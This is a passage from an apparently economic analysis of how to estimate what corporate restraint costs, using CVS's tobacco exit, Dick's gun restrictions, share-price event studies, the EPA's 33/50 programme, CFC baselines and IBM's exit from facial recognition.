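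The first results roughly match the forecast of 17 cents a share a year. CVS said that the exit had cost 3 cents a share in the third quarter of 2014. The shelves were fully clear of tobacco only for September, and one month's share of the forecast is just 1.4 cents, but the stores had probably been selling less tobacco all summer as stocks ran down. Fortune's *CVS Health’s tobacco ban hits retail sales after one month* (2014) reported a drag of 4.8 percentage points on same-store sales over the quarter, which is 60% of the drag in the first full quarter without tobacco. Applying that 60% to a quarter of the 17 cents gives about 2.6 cents, close to what CVS reported.

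### How many years to count

A headline gives one year of sales, but a permanent exit costs the company money every year. How many years to count depends on how long the company would have kept selling the product, which nobody knows. Cigarette sales were already falling, and some towns were banning them from pharmacies, so CVS would have lost part of the business anyway. The table below shows the value, in early 2014 dollars, of a $200 million yearly loss after tax under different assumptions. The discount rates of 8% and 12% are illustrative, and the first year's loss is counted at the end of that year.

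| How long the loss lasts | Discounted at 8% | Discounted at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $0.80 billion | $0.72 billion |
| 10 years | $1.34 billion | $1.13 billion |
| Forever, shrinking 5% a year | $1.54 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Forever, level | $2.50 billion | $1.67 billion |

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, mostly because of different assumptions about how long the loss lasts, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Critics who say CVS gave up only $200 million are counting one year's loss, not the total from the decision. That total can reach or pass $2 billion, so supporters who quote that figure may be close to the right total, but only by coincidence.

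People with a stake in the estimate can choose the time horizon that suits them. Managers who want to drop a product can tell their board that it has five years left, and the managers who run it can say twenty. For a historian, an internal forecast is better evidence than any press release because it wasn't written for the public. But its writers were usually trying to win an argument inside the company, so it helps to know which side they were on.

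### Dick's and its three estimates

Dick's Sporting Goods published much less than CVS, so outsiders cannot see the inputs needed to estimate its lost sales precisely. Published estimates for 2018 range from $150 million to about $300 million.

The three estimates seem to measure different things. Dick's put the cost of the new policy at $150 million. Ed Stack, the chief executive, gave $250 million for the age limit and the other changes together. Wahba reported in the autumn of 2019 that Dick's had lost $300 million in sales as customers defected to chains such as Cabela's and Bass Pro and to local dealers. That wording includes everything those customers used to buy at Dick's, not only guns and hunting gear. If the $150 million covers mainly guns and hunting gear, all three estimates could be roughly right.

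Stack's and Wahba's figures call for caution because they are so large relative to the company's whole decline. If $150 million was 1.7% of revenue, revenue was about $8.8 billion, and the 3.1% fall in same-store sales that year was worth about $270 million. Stack's figure would explain nearly all of that fall, and Wahba's more than all of it. These figures can be right only if sales would otherwise have held steady or grown, despite the discounting and the Under Armour decision that executives also blamed. The company's lower figure would leave part of the fall to other causes.

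Nearly everyone who quoted a number had a reason to prefer a large one. Stack was publishing a memoir about the decision. Managers explaining a bad year would rather blame a principled stand than a weak product range, and opponents of the policy wanted to show shareholders that it had hurt them. A memoir is useful evidence of what an executive argued and worried about, but it is a poor source for dollar figures.

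At a gross margin of 28.6%, the estimated $150 million to $300 million in lost sales would mean $43 million to $86 million in lost gross profit. But the larger sales loss may not be the larger profit loss, because guns have slim margins. If guns earned 10% and clothing 35%, losing $300 million in gun sales would cost $30 million in gross profit, while losing $150 million in clothing sales would cost $52.5 million.

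The Harvard Business School case study says apparel made up the loss over time. Same-store sales rose 1.7% in the first half of 2019, but after a 3.1% fall, they were still about 1.5% below where they had started. Dick's was also spending money to add batting cages and indoor golf ranges to its stores. To count apparel sales as replacing lost hunting sales, an analyst would need to show that apparel took the floor space or spending that had previously gone to hunting. Stack did not expect the old customers back, telling Wahba, "The ones that are mad at us, we've lost them."

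### What the calculation cannot show

Every figure so far depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, which is easy to forget when a company is growing. CVS's sales rose 9.9% in 2014, and its adjusted earnings, which leave out the two one-off items, rose 13.5% to $4.49 a share. When the third-quarter results came out, Bloomberg (2014) reported that prescription sales had "made up for the loss" of tobacco. Total sales had risen, but if CVS's forecast was right, the company would have earned $4.55 to $4.58 a share that year had it kept selling cigarettes. That figure appears in no accounts, so an outsider can only estimate it from the company's forecast, from a comparison like Goli and Chintagunta's, or from the share price, which is also an imperfect guide.

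The product's own accounts also leave out any gains from the exit elsewhere in the business. Sales from nonsmokers' extra visits appear in other departments. According to PBS, CVS's chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, expected an advantage in making deals with physicians, and income from those deals would appear in yet another part of the business. On the February call, John Heinbockel of Guggenheim Securities asked whether CVS had been able to estimate how much business its stand would win. Merlo talked about strategy and gave no number.

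The pharmacy benefit business earned an operating margin of about 4%, so it would have needed about $8 billion of extra yearly revenue to replace $330 million of profit. Its new contracts for 2015 came to $7 billion before subtracting lost clients. Even if the tobacco decision had won all of them, the benefit business alone would not quite have covered the loss, though members of the new plans may also have filled more prescriptions in CVS's stores. Merlo credited the contracts to service, competitive pricing and the combination of stores and benefit management, and did not mention tobacco. CVS never said how many of those clients would have signed without the tobacco decision.

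## Reading the cost from share prices

A pledge that lowers a company's future profits makes its shares worth less, so investors have to put a value on the pledge as soon as they hear of it. An *event study* measures how far the share price moved when the news came out. In principle, that movement reflects the pledge's total cost over all future years, minus any expected gains.

The method assumes that investors take in public news within a day or two and forecast its effects sensibly. They know less about the business than its managers do, so their forecast only approximates the cost managers expected, which is what bears on motive. The forecast has one advantage over a memoir or an interview, which is that investors made it on the day, with their own money at stake, and nobody can revise it afterwards.

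### The method step by step

The researcher first finds the day the news came out, called day 0. Because a company may announce after the exchange has closed, and news can leak early, most studies look at an *event window* of two or three days. In *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, a study of American companies' climate pledges, Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011) mainly used a window from the day before the announcement to the day after. They also dropped any announcement that coincided with other important news about the company, such as its earnings.

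The next step is to work out how the share normally behaves, using the *market model*:

*R*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *M*ₜ + *e*ₜ

*R*ₜ is the share's return on day *t*, its percentage change in value, and *M*ₜ is the return of the whole stock market. *b* measures how strongly the share follows the market, *a* is the share's average return when the market is flat, and *e*ₜ is the rest of the share's return. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn estimated *a* and *b* for each company from roughly a year of trading that ended three days before the announcement, so that the news could not affect the estimates.

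The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the one the model predicts, and the *cumulative abnormal return* is the sum over the window:

*AR*ₜ = *R*ₜ − (*a* + *b* × *M*ₜ)

*CAR* = sum of *AR*ₜ over the days in the window

Suppose a company worth $10 billion, with a drift of 0.02% a day and a *b* of 1.1, makes a pledge on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
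|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.30% | −0.31% | −0.50% | −0.19% |
| 0 | +0.50% | +0.57% | −1.80% | −2.37% |
| +1 | +0.20% | +0.24% | +0.90% | +0.66% |
| Total | | | | −1.90% |

The best estimate is that the pledge cost shareholders 1.9% of $10 billion, or $190 million. The share's 1.8% fall on day 0 does not account for the market's rise that day or the share's slight recovery the next day.

The last step is to test whether the movement could be chance. Shares move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the event, and the spread of *e*ₜ in the earlier period shows by how much. If *s* is the standard deviation of those unexplained movements and *L* is the number of days in the window, the test statistic is

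*t* = *CAR* ÷ (*s* × √*L*).

By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if *t* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen only one time in twenty if the event had no effect. If *s* is 1.5%, the invented company's *t* is −1.90 ÷ 2.60, or −0.73, which is far from significant. The 95% range around the estimate runs from a loss of about $700 million to a gain of about $320 million.

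For a group of *N* companies, the researcher divides the average cumulative abnormal return by *s* × √(*L*/*N*), the noise in that average, which shrinks as the group grows. This simple version assumes that the companies are equally volatile and that their events are unrelated. Real studies correct for the fact that shares often move more than usual around any news, and that events on the same dates share the same shocks. Many also count how many companies rose and how many fell, so that a few extreme cases cannot decide the result.

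### How big a loss one share price can show

A test has low *power* when it often misses a real effect. With unexplained daily movement of 1.5%, a single company's one-day abnormal return must exceed 1.96 × 1.5%, or about 2.9%, to be significant. The threshold rises to 4.2% over two days and 5.1% over three.

Whether a loss passes the threshold also depends partly on luck. If a pledge costs a company 2.9% of its value, the test detects the loss only about half the time, because the day's other news is as likely to hide part of it as to add to it. If the true cost is 1%, the test detects it about one time in ten. The measured loss is then at least 2.9%, about three times the true cost, because nothing smaller would have passed.

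CVS's exit from tobacco was a large sacrifice by the usual standards of corporate pledges, but it would have been hard to see in the share price. At about $66 a share, some 15 times its forecast 2014 earnings, CVS's 1.2 billion shares were worth roughly $80 billion. The $200 million of yearly profit it gave up was 0.25% of that. Investors care about the loss over all the years it would last. The earlier estimates of that loss, as percentages of $80 billion, are as follows.

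| How long the loss lasts | Share of CVS's market value, discounted at 12% and at 8% |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.9–1.0% |
| 10 years | 1.4–1.7% |
| Forever, shrinking 5% a year | 1.5–1.9% |
| Forever, level | 2.1–3.1% |

Only the highest estimate exceeds the 2.9% threshold. Investors could have expected a bigger loss, of nearly 4%, if they valued tobacco profit at the same 15 times earnings as the rest of the business, but that would have been odd for a product whose sales were already falling. If CVS's unexplained share price movement was 1% a day, the threshold drops to about 2%, and both estimates in the last row exceed it. Any contracts or goodwill that investors expected from the decision would have reduced the net loss.

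### Conflicting studies of CVS

Economists have nevertheless tried to estimate the cost from CVS's share price. *On business short-termism* (Gooding and Stephenson, 2018) found that the shares fell by about one percentage point on the day of the announcement, while those of rival pharmacy chains rose. One point was worth about $800 million, which matches the estimate for five years of lost profit. The match is weak evidence because the margin of error was 2.9 points either way, so the fall is consistent with every row of the table and with no loss at all. The rise in rivals' shares adds a little support for a loss, since Goli and Chintagunta later found that nearby rivals picked up CVS's tobacco customers.

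Andersen and Bauhoff (2017), in *The Share Price Effect of CVS Health's Announcement to Stop Selling Tobacco*, also found a short-term fall. They compared CVS with a *synthetic control*, a blend of other large companies weighted to track CVS closely before the announcement. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between CVS and the blend afterwards. Unlike the market model's single benchmark, the blend is made to resemble CVS, but it doesn't remove the noise in CVS's own price.

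By contrast, Liu, Li and Opara (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility and strategic company behaviour*, reported significant gains around the announcement on 5 February 2014 and much stronger ones around 1 October, the deadline CVS had set for ending tobacco sales. They found no net effect over the longer term and suggested that goodwill had offset the lost revenue.

The October result probably doesn't measure the effect of the pledge. Investors had known the date for eight months, and CVS had already cleared its shelves in September, so 1 October brought almost no news about tobacco. An unusual rise then more likely reflects something else about the company. The February results could differ because of the number of days measured or the benchmark. CVS held its quarterly earnings call four trading days after the announcement, so any window that long would mix the tobacco news with news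 of a strong pharmacy business. CVS's fall also looks worse when measured against rival chains, whose shares rose, than against the whole market.

Gooding and Stephenson also report that a year later CVS's shares had gained about twice as much as its competitors'. They take this as a sign that a company can accept a short-run fall in exchange for long-run growth. But a year is far too long a window to isolate the effect of one company's decision. Daily noise of 1.5% adds up to about 24% over 250 trading days, so CVS would have had to beat its benchmark by about 46 percentage points for the gain to be distinguishable from chance.

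The evidence from Dick's Sporting Goods is even weaker. Its shares rose 2% on the day it restricted gun sales, but that figure isn't adjusted for the market's movement. A share that moves 1.5% a day on its own can easily rise 2%, so we can infer very little from the rise about what investors thought the policy would cost.

### Pledges by groups of companies

Researchers usually reduce the noise by studying many companies at once. With the same 1.5% of daily noise, they need about 53 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 1% over three days.

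Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn compared two programmes. Climate Leaders, which the US Environmental Protection Agency started in 2002, required companies to measure their greenhouse gas emissions, set a reduction goal for the next five to ten years, and report progress every year. Ceres, a network of environmental groups, asked companies to endorse ten broad principles on matters such as waste and energy, and to publish reports. A Climate Leaders pledge was therefore specific enough for investors to estimate its cost.

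Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn began with 253 companies that joined one programme or the other. They left out private and foreign companies, those without a clear announcement date and those with competing news, and added later announcements of emission goals. The final sample had 117 announcements from 1993 to 2008. Their main results, measured over three days and excluding autumn 2008, were as follows.

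| Announcement | Number | Average abnormal return | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining Climate Leaders | 58 | −1.00% | 19 | 39 |
| Setting an emissions goal | 16 | −1.13% | 4 | 12 |
| Endorsing the Ceres principles | 19 | +0.45% | 12 | 7 |

The first two results are statistically significant and the third is not. As the theory of cheap talk would predict, investors marked down companies for a measurable promise and ignored a general one. But 19 companies is a small sample, and with daily noise of 1.5%, the Ceres result is consistent with anything from an average loss of 0.7% to an average gain of 1.6%. Endorsing the principles may therefore have lowered share prices too.

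The Climate Leaders result is less secure than the table suggests and depends on leaving out the autumn of 2008. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn excluded those months because the financial crisis had made prices extremely volatile. This is reasonable, since a market model fitted to calmer months predicts badly in a crash. But when they included those months, the average for all announcements shrank from −0.73% to −0.20% and failed both of the main tests. The difference comes from only 16 announcements, which must have averaged a gain of almost 3%.

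The size of the loss is puzzling as well. The companies that joined Climate Leaders had a mean market value of $93 billion and lost an average of $3 billion each. Those that named a goal typically aimed to cut emissions by 16% over about seven years. Investors seem unlikely to have thought such a cut would cost $3 billion. Some of the fall may reflect what they inferred about the companies that chose to join. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn applied a statistical correction for this self-selection and got broadly the same results, but they accept that they cannot entirely rule out its effect.

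Companies were more likely to join if they had received more shareholder proposals on climate change or if their rules gave shareholders less power over managers. Share prices fell further at companies where shareholders had less power. This complicates reading a price fall as a sign of sincerity, because shareholders paid for a promise that managers made.

A second study of the same programme, Keele and DeHart's *Partners of USEPA Climate Leaders* (2011), found an average gain of 0.56% on the day of the announcement, which was not significant. It found significant losses over two of the three longer windows. Both studies therefore found losses, but in the second they came on the days around the announcement, not on the day itself. Leaks and slow reactions could produce that pattern, and so could unrelated news.

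### Good news and gains

*Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about environmental initiatives. Flammer searched the *Wall Street Journal* from 1980 to 2009 for articles about American companies and the environment, using terms such as "oil spill", "recycling" and "global warming", and removed articles that also reported other major news. That left 117 reports of environmentally friendly behaviour and 156 of harmful behaviour. Over the day of publication and the day before, shares rose by 0.84% on average after friendly news and fell by 0.65% after harmful news. Both results were statistically significant, and 79 of the 117 companies with friendly news saw a gain.

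She argues that care for the environment brings a company resources that competitors lack, such as a better reputation and less wasted energy and material. On this view, the average green initiative brings in or saves more money than it costs. The gains also shrank over the three decades, which she attributes to rising expectations, since a new recycling programme earns little praise once most companies have one.

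Withdrawal from South Africa is a closer parallel to dropping a product. During the 1980s, many American companies sold or closed their operations there under pressure from opponents of apartheid. The withdrawals had great political significance, but Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, found that the announcements had little discernible effect on the companies' value. Their explanation was that most of these companies had done very little business in South Africa to begin with.

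Most of the wider evidence concerns harmful events. *Shareholders and the environment* (Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens, 2021) reviews more than 100 event studies of environmental news, from industrial accidents and lawsuits to regulation and voluntary initiatives. Share prices fell temporarily by about 2% on average after harmful events, but the median fall was only 0.6%, so a minority of severe cases accounts for much of the average. Flammer describes one severe case, in which BP's shares fell from $59.50 on the day of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in April 2010 to $28.90 at the end of June. A loss that large is obvious without a statistical test, but the typical fall is far too small for a test on a single company to detect.

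Capelle-Blancard and colleagues conclude that investors' reactions are too weak to discipline polluters. Such weak reactions also limit what we can learn about pledges from share prices. If a pollution scandal moves share prices by less than 1%, the effect of a promise to be a little cleaner will usually be too small to detect in one company's shares.

### Why the results clash

Flammer's gains don't necessarily contradict the losses in Climate Leaders, because the two studies sampled different events. Flammer's friendly events were ones reported in a newspaper, and they included recycling and cuts in hazardous waste, which can save a company money or protect it from lawsuits. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn studied promises to cut greenhouse gases, which federal law mostly did not regulate at the time, so members had few fines or lawsuits to avoid. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn point out that earlier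 studies tended to find gains where an initiative reduced legal or regulatory risk. Climate Leaders also began in 2002, when the gains that Flammer measured had already shrunk.

Screening events can also affect a study's result. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn discarded 78 of 195 dated announcements because other news came out at the same time. This is good practice, but companies choose when to announce, and those that bundle a pledge with other news may differ from the rest. The other news was mostly good, which at least suggests that companies were not using green pledges to distract from bad results.

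If the date is wrong, the share-price reaction falls outside the window being measured. Flammer used the newspaper's publication date and included the day before, since the event had often happened then. A company that joins a voluntary programme may have told some people weeks before it issued a press release, so investors may already know the news when the release appears.

Widening the window guards against dating errors but lets in more noise and unrelated news. In Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn's study, the average loss on joining Climate Leaders was 0.59% over two days, 1.00% over three and 1.50% over five, while the number of usable companies fell from 61 to 47. The shortest window therefore puts the cost at well under half the longest window's estimate. Flammer's results held when she lengthened her window by a few days, but weakened somewhat, and she warns that long windows sharply reduce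 the power of the tests.

Researchers make many choices in these studies, including the window and the benchmark, and journals tend to prefer clear findings. With effects this small, some published results are probably due to chance. A result that holds across several windows and benchmarks is therefore safer to trust than one that appears with only one combination.

### What a flat price can mean

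People sometimes cite a share price that didn't move as proof that a pledge was cheap. To see why this doesn't follow, let *C* be the net cost of actually carrying out the restraint, as a share of the company's value. Let *p* be the probability that investors gave to the restraint before the announcement, and *q* the probability they give it afterwards. Leaving noise aside,

fall in share price = (*q* − *p*) × *C*.

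The price responds only to the change in what investors expect. The table shows how different situations can produce nearly the same result.

| Situation | *C* | *p* | *q* | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, surprising and believed | 4% | 10% | 90% | 3.2% |
| Cheap | 0.3% | 10% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Expensive but disbelieved | 4% | 10% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Expensive but expected | 4% | 80% | 90% | 0.4% |
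| Moderately expensive | 2% | 10% | 90% | 1.6% |

With a threshold of 2.9%, only the first row is likely to show a detectable drop, and even that will often fail the test. The company in the last row is giving up 2% of its value, but its share price would usually show no detectable drop.

Other evidence can help to separate these cases. An analyst who knows the product's margin can check whether *C* could be large. For CVS, the company's own forecast ruled out a trivial cost. Earlier news reports show whether investors had reason to expect the announcement. Disbelief is harder to detect, but if investors doubted the promise, the shares should fall when the company carries it out. Liu and colleagues found that CVS's shares rose as it stopped selling cigarettes, which is evidence against disbelief.

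Because *C* is a net figure, the share price can also stay flat when a company makes a large sacrifice that investors expect it to earn back in full. Several leading AI companies are not publicly traded, so they have no share price to study.

### What a fall does and does not prove

A significant fall in the share price is stronger evidence of cost than a flat price. It shows that investors expected the company to lose more than it gained, at least if they were reacting to the pledge itself and not to something it revealed about the company. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn raise the second possibility for fast-growing companies, whose shares fell further than others when they joined Climate Leaders. Investors may have thought the emission cuts would be more expensive for a growing company, or they may have concluded that a company spending money on such a programme had fewer profitable projects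 than they had believed.

Even a fall in share price that does measure the cost of the pledge doesn't show whether the company will keep it. The lost market value looks like a sunk cost in the signaling sense, but the company can recover much of it by quietly going back on its word. The shares should then rise, because investors would expect the old profits again. By the time Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn wrote, 11 of the 181 companies that had joined Climate Leaders had left it.

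## Was the product already declining?

A company that drops a product gives up only what the product would still have earned, so last year's sales overstate the loss if sales were already falling. The same problem arises when a company promises to cut something harmful, such as pollution, that it was already cutting. To estimate the cost, an analyst needs a *baseline*, the level against which to measure the change. People often use a past year's figure because it is easy to look up, but the right baseline is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the decision or promise.

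### A shrinking product

Suppose a product made a company $20 million in profit last year, and the company now gives it up for good. One analyst assumes the product would have kept making $20 million a year. Another notices that the profit has been falling by 15% a year and assumes it would have kept falling at that rate.

| | Held constant ($ million) | Shrinking 15% a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
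| Year 1 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Year 2 | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| Year 5 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| Year 10 | 20.0 | 3.9 |
| Total over ten years | 200 | 91 |
| Value today of all future years, discounted at 8% | 250 | 74 |

Ignoring the decline more than triples the estimated cost. Getting its speed slightly wrong matters much less, since the estimate is $100 million for a decline of 10% a year and $57 million for one of 20%. If the product was growing, last year's figure can understate the sacrifice. With profit growth of 3% a year, the company would have given up $412 million.

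CVS's cigarette sales were already falling, and DuPont's margins on CFCs were weak. But falling sales don't always mean that customers were losing interest. Managers who plan to leave a business may cause part of the decline themselves by no longer investing in it. Kroger mentioned both softer demand and its own retreat from the gun business. If managers ran a product down for the same reason they later gave in public, the earlier losses are part of the cost of the restraint. If they did it because other goods could earn more on the same shelves, leaving cost the company little. Rivals' sales can help separate the market's decline from the company's choices, because a fall in demand would also affect rivals with no plan to leave.

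### Comparing with companies that made no pledge

Difference-in-differences, the method that Goli and Chintagunta applied to CVS's rivals, turns this kind of comparison into an estimate:

effect of the pledge = (*P*₂ − *P*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁)

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the pledging companies' average outcomes before and after the pledge, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the same averages for companies that made no pledge. If pledging companies cut their pollution from 100 to 60 while the others cut theirs from 100 to 75, the pledge accounts for a cut of 15, not 40.

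The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had pledged, even if they started at different levels. As *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, nobody can test this assumption, because it is about what would have happened without the pledge. Researchers usually check whether the groups changed alike in earlier years. A match makes the assumption more plausible, but with only a few years of data the check can easily miss a real difference. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) therefore advises researchers to report how likely their check was to detect a difference, and how much their conclusions would change if the trends were not quite parallel.

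The assumption is especially doubtful for voluntary pledges because companies choose whether to make them. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) showed in *Selection and parallel trends* that whether the assumption holds despite such choices depends on what drives the choice and how outcomes move over time. Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, ran simulations and concluded that the assumption is usually not credible when past outcomes influence who joins. Suppose an unusually dirty year embarrasses a factory's owner into joining a clean-up programme. The factory's pollution would probably have fallen the next year anyway, but the method would attribute the fall to the programme.

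### The 33/50 programme

Economists have studied one set of voluntary pledges closely because American law already required factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners pledged anything. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The figures include waste that factories sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The agency offered companies publicity and certificates, and those that dropped out faced no penalty.

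Nearly 1,300 companies joined the 33/50 programme. According to EPA (1999), they were 13% of those eligible, but their factories had produced more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early.

EPA officials used 1988 as the baseline because it was the latest year with data available when they designed the programme. This let companies count cuts they had made before EPA asked for any. The companies whose pledges could be compared with 1988 promised to cut 370 million pounds. By 1990, the year before the first invitations, they had already cut 164 million pounds, or 44% of what they would promise. While the programme was still running, *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, found that 40% of the reductions up to then had happened before the programme existed, and that 26% had come from companies outside it.

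EPA's final figures are detailed enough for a simple difference-in-differences.

| Group | 1988 (million pounds) | 1990 | 1995 | Change 1988–90 | Change 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 743 | 338 | −20.5% | −54.6% |
| Non-participants | 562 | 522 | 335 | −7.1% | −35.8% |

After 1990, participants' releases fell by about 19 percentage points more than non-participants' did. But participants' releases had already been falling faster before the programme began, so its apparent effect depends on what we assume they would have done without it.

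| Participants' assumed path without the programme | Predicted releases in 1995 (million pounds) | Cut credited to the programme (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the 1988 level | 935 | 597 |
| Stayed at the 1990 level | 743 | 406 |
| Fell after 1990 by as many pounds as non-participants | 556 | 219 |
| Fell after 1990 by the same percentage as non-participants | 477 | 139 |
| Kept falling at their own 1988–90 rate | 420 | 82 |
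| Fell at their own 1988–90 rate, plus the speed-up seen among non-participants | 316 | −21 |

The estimates range from almost 600 million pounds to slightly below zero. The choice between pounds and percentages alone changes the answer by more than half, because participants started with larger releases. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes more generally that trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another.

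In the last row, the programme has no effect. Participants' releases fell by 10.8% a year before 1990 and by 14.6% a year afterwards. Non-participants' releases fell by 3.6% a year before 1990 and by 8.5% a year afterwards, so their decline sped up slightly more.

This last estimate uses only two years of earlier data. EPA concentrated on the heaviest polluters, and some of them may have had unusually high releases in 1988. If so, part of their early fall was a return to normal, which would have biased the results of Shahn's method too. The comparison could also hide a real effect. EPA (2016) notes that all polluters face the threat of regulation, so non-participants may also cut their releases, which would narrow the gap between the groups over time.

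A law also caused part of the fall. One of the 17 chemicals was the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, whose production the United States banned from 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. Releases of the solvent fell by 88% between 1988 and 1995, and it accounted for about a fifth of the total reduction up to 1996. Reductions in the other 16 chemicals still met the 50% target, as EPA points out.

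### Why the studies of 33/50 disagree

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the American chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for companies' choice of whether to join, they found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, which suggests that participants could expect to recover the initial cost.

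Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 manufacturing industries from 1991 to 1995. They found that the programme may have attracted some of the heaviest polluters, but that an "independent trend" explained the fall in releases. (The two Khannas are different economists.)

According to Innes and Sam (2008), the two studies differ mainly in how they treat time. Vidovic and Khanna argued that the programme's effect vanishes once the analysis includes *time effects*, separate terms for each year that absorb whatever changed for all companies that year. Without them, a study can credit a programme with a decline that non-participants shared. The two studies also cover different industries and years. If non-participants gradually caught up, a study that stops in 1993 could find a real early effect that fades in data running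 to 1995.

The gap between participants and non-participants also depends on which companies are compared. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found almost no gap in their later sample of publicly owned companies. Between 1991 and 1995, the 197 participants cut their releases by 42.4% and the 171 non-participants by 43.6%. Among all the companies in EPA's records, including private ones, participants cut theirs by 41.8% and non-participants by 30.4%. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that their smaller sample may not be representative, and they repeated the analysis on a larger one.

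That later study compared factories belonging to companies that had all joined. Of 2,034 factories, 126 had made a commitment of their own. EPA praised companies, not individual factories, so a factory gained nothing extra by making its own commitment. The committed factories cut their releases by 46.3% and the others by 42.8%, but the study found no evidence that the commitments caused the fall. The larger sample of 8,583 factories gave the same result.

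The finding is weaker than it sounds, because so few factories in the main sample had made commitments. In one of the main models, releases at a committed factory are an estimated 43% lower than they would otherwise have been, with a margin of error from 75% lower to 29% higher. The effect is statistically significant in one of the three main models. The study can't rule out a large effect, though it doesn't prove one. Bi and Khanna (2012) also used factory-level commitments. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of that work, which included factories whose parent companies had never joined, found a significant reduction.

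Whichever side is right about the programme, companies had to do less to meet their pledges than the headline figure suggests. EPA reported that participants cut their releases by 64% from 1988 to 1995, but about a third of that cut came before the programme began, and non-participants' releases fell too, by 40%.

### Raising output before the baseline year

Companies could not have inflated their 1988 releases to make the 33/50 targets easier, because the programme did not exist yet. But a company that sees a pledge or treaty coming may have time to inflate its baseline. Suppose it normally makes 100 tons of a chemical a year and expects to have to halve its output from a baseline year. If it makes 110 tons in that year, it can then cut production to 55 tons and announce a reduction of 55 tons, although it is making only 45 tons less than normal.

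The Montreal Protocol set its limits on CFCs as cuts from each country's 1986 production. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund's *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (2003) looked for signs that producers had raised their output beforehand. World production of the two main CFCs had fallen by about 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer. It then grew by about 6% a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating.

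A reversal alone proves little, since economic growth also raises demand. Auffhammer and colleagues therefore modelled the United States and the rest of the world (mainly European and Japanese producers) as two rivals, each choosing its output in response to the other's. They controlled for national income and the price of oil, a raw material for CFCs, and estimated how many extra tons each side produced when the other produced one more.

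| Period | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–74, before the discovery | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–82, after the discovery | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–87, during the negotiations | 0.58 | 1.78 |

American producers became less aggressive, while producers elsewhere became more aggressive. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that these changes added about 200,000 tons of CFCs in the years just before the treaty, roughly 1% of all the CFCs ever made.

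The evidence that producers were preparing for the treaty is weaker than this figure implies. Nearly all of the increase outside the United States had happened by 1982, before the negotiations. The United States banned non-essential aerosols in 1978, and the paper's interpretation is that foreign producers were moving into markets that American producers had lost. The further rise from 1.69 to 1.78 is well within the margin of error. The 200,000 tons also come from comparing 1983–87 with 1958–74, so they include the earlier change, and a comparison with 1975–82 would give a much smaller number. The study used only about 30 years of national totals, with no figures for individual companies or plants. The paper warns that the model may be misspecified and that the study cannot examine the exact nature of the behaviour.

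Companies have a real incentive to inflate their baselines, even if its effect on CFCs is uncertain. An old baseline lets companies count cuts they had already made, but a recent one is easier to inflate. Averaging several years from before anyone discussed the pledge reduces both problems. A company that chooses its own baseline can pick its worst year. In the 33/50 program, EPA could not measure the numerical goals of 228 companies against 1988, in some cases because the companies had chosen a different baseline year.

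### Facial recognition in June 2020

There is often little public evidence of how a company's product was doing before the company pulled back from it, and this was true of facial recognition at IBM and Amazon. On 8 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020) called this "the boldest move yet by a Big Tech firm" against discriminatory uses of the technology in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. The same month, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition, its face-matching service, for one year.

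IBM gave up very little current income by leaving facial recognition. CNBC reported that the business did not generate significant revenue, and TechCrunch suggested that it brought in little if any, according to Biometric Update. IBM also planned to keep supporting existing customers, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that IBM had made its decisions over a period of months, according to The Jerusalem Post, which puts the start of the exit before Floyd's death on 25 May. These reports show that the business was small, but not that it was shrinking. If IBM expected government demand to grow, it gave up more than its current income from the business.

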